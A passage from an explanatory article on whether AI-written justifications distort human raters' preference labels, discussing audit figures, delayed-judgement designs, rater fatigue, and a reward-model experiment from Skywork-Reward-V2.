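Acceptance of wrong answers rises from 40% to 50% in both of the last two rows, so that figure alone can't show whether the justifications were useless. In the third row, raters only became more willing to accept answers, so the developer should stop showing them the justifications. In the last row, raters became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but also too lenient. If they kept that improvement but returned to their original strictness, they would accept about 77% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones. It would be worth trying a stricter instruction, such as requiring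 raters to identify the sentence in the source that supports the answer, and then repeating the audit.

Even when the correct answer isn't known, the developer can measure how easily arguments sway raters. For a pair of poems, the software could show half of the raters a case for A and the other half an equally long case for B. If A wins 60% of the vote in the first group and 45% in the second, the choice of argument shifted A's share by 15 percentage points. On questions where that shift is large, a label collected after a one-sided justification is weak evidence about the poems.

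### What raters will put up with

The extra steps may add less time than expected. The radiologists who made provisional diagnoses took a median of 139 seconds per image, and those who saw the AI's predictions immediately took 152, but individuals varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. Reading sources and opposing cases will take longer.

Raters may also dislike the work. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment found the delayed designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add mental load and worsen performance. A frustrated rater may click through the first judgement just to reach the next page, which would make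 her "unaided judgement" worthless.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such measures only when they are likely to improve the decision. A developer could use the full procedure where the audit finds that justifications mislead people, and ask for a single judgement elsewhere.

### The missing test on a reward model

No published trial appears to have randomly shown or hidden justifications during real preference collection and then measured the reward models trained on the resulting labels. The experiments above measured people's verdicts, and better verdicts on a few hundred items don't guarantee a better reward model.

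The closest result is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models. The same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When they also saw a language model's notes on the task, such as how controversial it was and what a good response should have, the gain rose to 1.1 points. The gain was largest when they could also use search engines and leading language models.

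The three sets weren't perfectly matched. Before the experiment, reward models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as the 0.7-point gap between the first two results. The notes described the task without justifying either response, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a justification. It does suggest that showing raters only the two responses is a poor way to protect their judgement.
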